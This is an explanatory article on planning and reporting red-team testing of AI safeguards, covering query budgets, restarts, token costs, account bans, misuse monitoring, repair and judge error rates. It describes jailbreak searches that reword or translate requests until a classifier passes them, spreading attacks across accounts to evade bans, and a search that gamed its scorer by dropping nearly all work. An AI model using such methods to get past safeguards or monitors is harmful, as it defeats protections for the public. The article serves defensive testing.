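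Two teams of expert human testers spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in one cyber test and found no universal jailbreak. Anvil broke the hardest set of cyber tasks on the protected Opus 5 with an average of about 2,800 messages per task. The models and goals were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that a request count means little without a description of who sent the requests.

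Anvil also has advantages over an ordinary attacker, because its tools can probe the classifiers' scores and its attacking model runs without safeguards. When Anthropic switched those safeguards on, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, mostly at the first request. Stronger attacking models generally broke through more often, as in the earlier research on capability gaps.

More than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to reword or translate one request until it passed the classifier. This is close to the local search that a (1+1) strategy performs, except that a capable language model writes the changes.

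### Restarts, depth and different methods

A team with 5,000 queries can run one long search or several short ones, and the better choice depends on how searches fail. The table covers the earlier example of a search that needs five improvements of 400 queries each, along with a version in which half of all starting points cannot lead to a jailbreak.

| Split of 5,000 queries | Success if every start can work | Success if half the starts are dead ends |
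|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 5,000 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 2 runs of 2,500 | 94% | 61% |
| 5 runs of 1,000 | 44% | 24% |

One restart is a good precaution against a dead end, but four restarts leave every run too short.

Oved, Pony and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) for evolutionary searches in which a language model writes computer programs. They ran three methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps each, and calculated from the logs what every smaller combination of runs and steps would have achieved.

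The best split between the number of runs and the steps per run varied widely. On a task about scheduling work for language-model servers, with about a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. On another task, one method stopped improving after 40 steps. The ranking of the methods also changed with the budget. On a data-transfer task, the method that ranked last with a single run ranked first with 40 runs.

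Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict the best way to split a query budget without trying several. But a red team can copy their procedure by logging a modest number of long runs and then working out what shorter runs would have found, without any extra queries.

Only some of these program-search results should transfer to jailbreaks. Red teams can just as easily make the mistake of ranking methods on one run each, and He and colleagues found a similar reversal between TAP and Best-of-N as the number of queries grew. The particular splits don't transfer, because program search has a graded score that can nearly always be improved, while a jailbreak search may sit on a plateau where extra depth helps no more than extra random attempts. Providers can also close a red team's accounts, which isn't a risk in program search.

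Scoring errors are a problem in both fields. With more runs, one of the methods found a scheduler that scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction out of 100 and dropping the rest. Two of its 40 runs did this. A red team that adds restarts should expect to find more of its judge's mistakes and set aside money to check for them.

There is also a case for splitting the budget between methods. In the biological tests, Claude sorted samples of the attacks into 54 strategies. Human testers and Anvil both found 30 of them, people alone found 18, and Anvil alone found 6. The strategies only Anvil found had a higher median score than those only people found (0.65 against 0.38), and Anvil usually did better with the shared strategies too. But a company that dropped its human testers because of the headline results would have missed a third of the strategies.

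### Tokens as well as queries

Two searches that make the same number of queries can use very different numbers of tokens. In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens used in 600 existing runs of program search. Each new program from an evolutionary search took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independently written program took 4,000 to 6,000. Evolutionary search uses more because it shows the model its current program and some earlier ones, which get longer as the search goes on.

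When evolutionary search and independent sampling got the same number of tokens, independent sampling could make about six times as many attempts, and evolutionary search lost most of its advantage. It beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, including one tie within the margin of error. It won by 23% to 28% on the other three, which were all versions of one geometry problem where improving a good solution continued to help.

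With more money, evolution may compare better with independent sampling than these margins suggest. Its scores were still rising at the largest budget compared, while those of independent sampling had mostly levelled off. The sixfold ratio applies only to programs. A (1+1) search that swaps tokens at random needs no attacker model, so each attempt costs the same as one in Best-of-N.

When a red team uses a language model to write attacks, one long run costs more than several short runs with the same total number of queries to the target, if the attacker model rereads the run's transcript before each new attempt. Suppose each exchange adds 800 tokens to the transcript. One run of 50 queries makes the attacker reread 980,000 tokens, while ten runs of five queries make it reread 80,000. Caching reduces the price of rereading, but the long run remains more expensive.

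Queries still need to be counted separately from the attacker's own tokens, because a provider sees only the queries and bases its limits and bans on them.

### Whether testers should get more feedback than attackers

The main reason to show testers the classifier's scores is that developers have less time than attackers. Attackers have weeks or months after a model's release, while its developer may have only hours or days to test it beforehand. Seeing the scores can help testers search more before release. Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks, while Anthropic's earlier automated system completed 75 on a similar budget. The earlier system lacked tools both for probing scores and for exploring complex strategies, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scores alone helped.

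Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* makes the same argument about human testers. It reports that deeper access let government red teams find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. The teams could test safeguard prototypes before they went live and compare model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected.

However, a jailbreak found using internal scores may be one that no outsider could find at a realistic cost. A developer could spend weeks fixing it while one that is easier to find stays open. The number of queries it took also doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend. Anyone who can see the scores could also leak information that makes real attacks cheaper.

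A team can answer the objection about costs by searching with all the feedback available, fixing what it finds, and then running a second search with API-only access to estimate what an attacker would pay. If the first search finds nothing, that is better evidence of safety than a clean result from the second, because the testers had more help. A jailbreak found with only API access is more worrying than one that took the extra feedback to find.

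### Whether to test with account bans on or off

Testing with account bans on measures the system that criminals face. This matters especially for evolutionary search, because its queries are easy to spot. AISI's $210 attack on OpenAI's classifier used accounts exempt from bans, and with bans on it might have ended after a small fraction of its queries.

Testing with account bans turned off shows the team how strong the classifiers are by themselves. This matters because a patient attacker can spread a search over many accounts, and someone who obtains a finished jailbreak may need only a few queries to use it. If the test stops when the first account is banned, the team won't learn whether the next thousand queries would have worked.

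Exemptions carry their own risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, had access to models without the biological filters. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so Anthropic could identify the exchanges the filters would have flagged only by going back to the raw transcripts.

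A sensible compromise is to suspend the bans but keep the logs, and to record when each ban would have happened. One test then shows both how many queries the search needed and how many accounts an attacker would have lost. The number of accounts is only an estimate, because a real attacker who started losing accounts would probably slow down or vary the queries more.

### Search, monitoring or repair

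Developers can pay for search to find failures before anyone exploits them, and use monitoring to identify people who are exploiting the model, including through jailbreaks that the red team missed.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method that takes little extra compute. Claude assesses each conversation for misuse immediately after replying, which adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Fable 5, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it classified as high priority. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The percentages leave out any jailbreak that both Claude and the stronger classifier miss.

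A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for judging single conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. The system would flag about 78 of those, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Flags are much more informative when counted across an account. Over 100 conversations, an ordinary user would collect about one flag, while someone whose conversations were all attempts at misuse would collect about 78. Monitoring is well suited to catching a long search. It is less useful against a single harmful answer, because the user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews the flag.

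Once a team has found more failures than it can fix, repairing them is more useful than searching for more. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol one graphics card and 12 hours to repair a small open-weight model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. On questions held back until the end, judgments of harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 to 1. Wrongful refusals rose from none to 25 of 348, above the limit Skye and Eam had set. They tested ordinary harmful questions, so the result doesn't show how well the repaired model would resist a search for jailbreaks.

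Anthropic's work on leaks of hidden reasoning shows why a new search is needed after a repair. After several updates to the classifiers, the share of saved attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. But when Anvil could adapt to the new classifiers, it needed only about three times as many requests as before for half of its sessions to succeed. The number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. Replaying old attacks therefore greatly overstated the improvement against an attacker who could adapt. Leaks in real traffic also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% of attempts on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1, although 智东西 adds that other safeguards had improved over the same period.

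How to split the budget between search and monitoring depends on how much damage one answer can do. If a single answer could help someone make a weapon, monitoring comes too late, so most of the money should go to search. When harm takes hundreds of successful exchanges, as in a long cyberattack, there are many chances to stop it through monitoring.

### What a report should state

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of what goes wrong when a report leaves out the budget. An earlier study compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model and found success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison can't show which attack is better. In a replication on a smaller Llama 2 model, *Comparison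 requires valid measurement* found that sending each harmful request unaltered 50 times at a high temperature succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88%, with a similar number of attempts and a slightly different judge.

A report should also give the judge's error rates for each model and each attack. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

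TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model measures 60%. If the same judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, it measures 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so its overall accuracy would give no warning of the problem.

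The requests also need checking. In one widely used set, ten requests were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but only one was a clear violation. A high success rate on the other nine is weak evidence about a model's safety.

The stopping rule matters because many teams stop at the first success. If the true rate is 1% and a team reports one success divided by the number of attempts, its reports will average 4.7%, because lucky early successes produce very high estimates. A team that continues to the k-th success, with k at least 2, can get an estimate that is right on average by reporting (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts.

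The report should also describe enforcement, including which classifiers were running and whether the accounts were exempt from bans. Counting successes also gives a trivial jailbreak the same weight as a disastrous one. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks instead rates each one from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a clearly defined rate for each model, the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt. The company tests new models with attacks from its public red-teaming contests.

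| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Single-attempt rates are good for comparing models, because every model gets the same small budget, but they poorly predict what a persistent attacker will achieve. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 76% of the time. The success rate rises more slowly with added attempts when some requests are much harder than others, as in the Beta model.

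Success also depends on who is searching. In Gray Swan's contest totals, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, ever had a success, so the average rate doesn't describe either group.

### An example budget

Suppose a company has $8,000 to test a customer-service assistant on 50 harmful requests before release, and can hire experts at $100 an hour. At the same hypothetical token prices as before ($5 per million for input and $25 for output), one query to the assistant costs 2 cents and one verdict from the judge costs 1 cent. An independent attempt with random alterations therefore costs 3 cents. An adaptive attempt, in which an attacker model reads the earlier attempts and writes a new one, adds 5 cents on average, for a total of 8 cents.

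| Stage | Work | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 independent attempts at each of 50 requests | 10,000 | $300 |
| Pilot | Two adaptive methods on 10 requests, 4 runs of 50 queries each | 4,000 | $320 |
| Main search | Both methods on 28 requests, 20 runs of 20 queries each | 22,400 | $1,792 |
| Experts | 40 hours on the 20 requests that remain | 1,000 | $4,030 |
| Checking | 5 hours of reading, and 20 resends of each winning input | 720 | $522 |
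| Retest | Replays, then 8 new runs per method on each of 36 requests | 12,240 | $943 |
| Total | | 50,360 | $7,907 |

The baseline comes first because it uses few queries and removes the easy requests. A person reads each reported success as it comes in, so that a mistake by the judge doesn't end the search on that request. Suppose the baseline succeeds on 18 of 50 requests, leaving 32.

The pilot tests two adaptive methods on 10 of those 32 requests. Suppose 9 of its 80 runs succeed, breaking 4 requests, and 7 of the 9 successes come within the first 20 queries. If every run had stopped at 20 queries, the pilot would have found 7 successes in at most 1,600 queries, compared with 9 in 4,000. The team therefore chooses short runs for the main search. This is risky because the requests broken in the pilot were probably easier than the remaining ones, which may need longer runs.

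The main search covers the 28 unbroken requests and breaks 8. The experts then work on the remaining 20, with access to the classifier's decisions, and break 6. The experts account for half the cost but only 2% of the queries, so a report that gave only the number of queries would not show how much the company spent on them.

All of this runs on accounts exempt from bans, with full logging. If the provider would normally close an account after 200 flags, and half the queries in the main search raise a flag, an attacker would have lost 56 accounts in that search alone.

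After repairing the system, the company replays the 36 inputs that had worked, and all of them now fail. New adaptive runs still find jailbreaks for 15 of the 36 requests. The repair blocked the known attacks but left some of the weaknesses behind them, so the company has to decide whether to delay the release or rely on monitoring.

Fourteen of the 50 requests never produced a harmful answer in 200 independent attempts and at least 40 adaptive runs each. At 95% confidence, the chance of a harmful answer to any one of them is below 1.5% per independent attempt and below about 7% per adaptive run. That confidence applies to one request at a time, so among 50 requests two or three could exceed their limits. The limits also apply to the system before the repair. The company retested only the 36 requests that had produced harmful answers, so it has no measurements of the other 14 on the version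 it is about to release.
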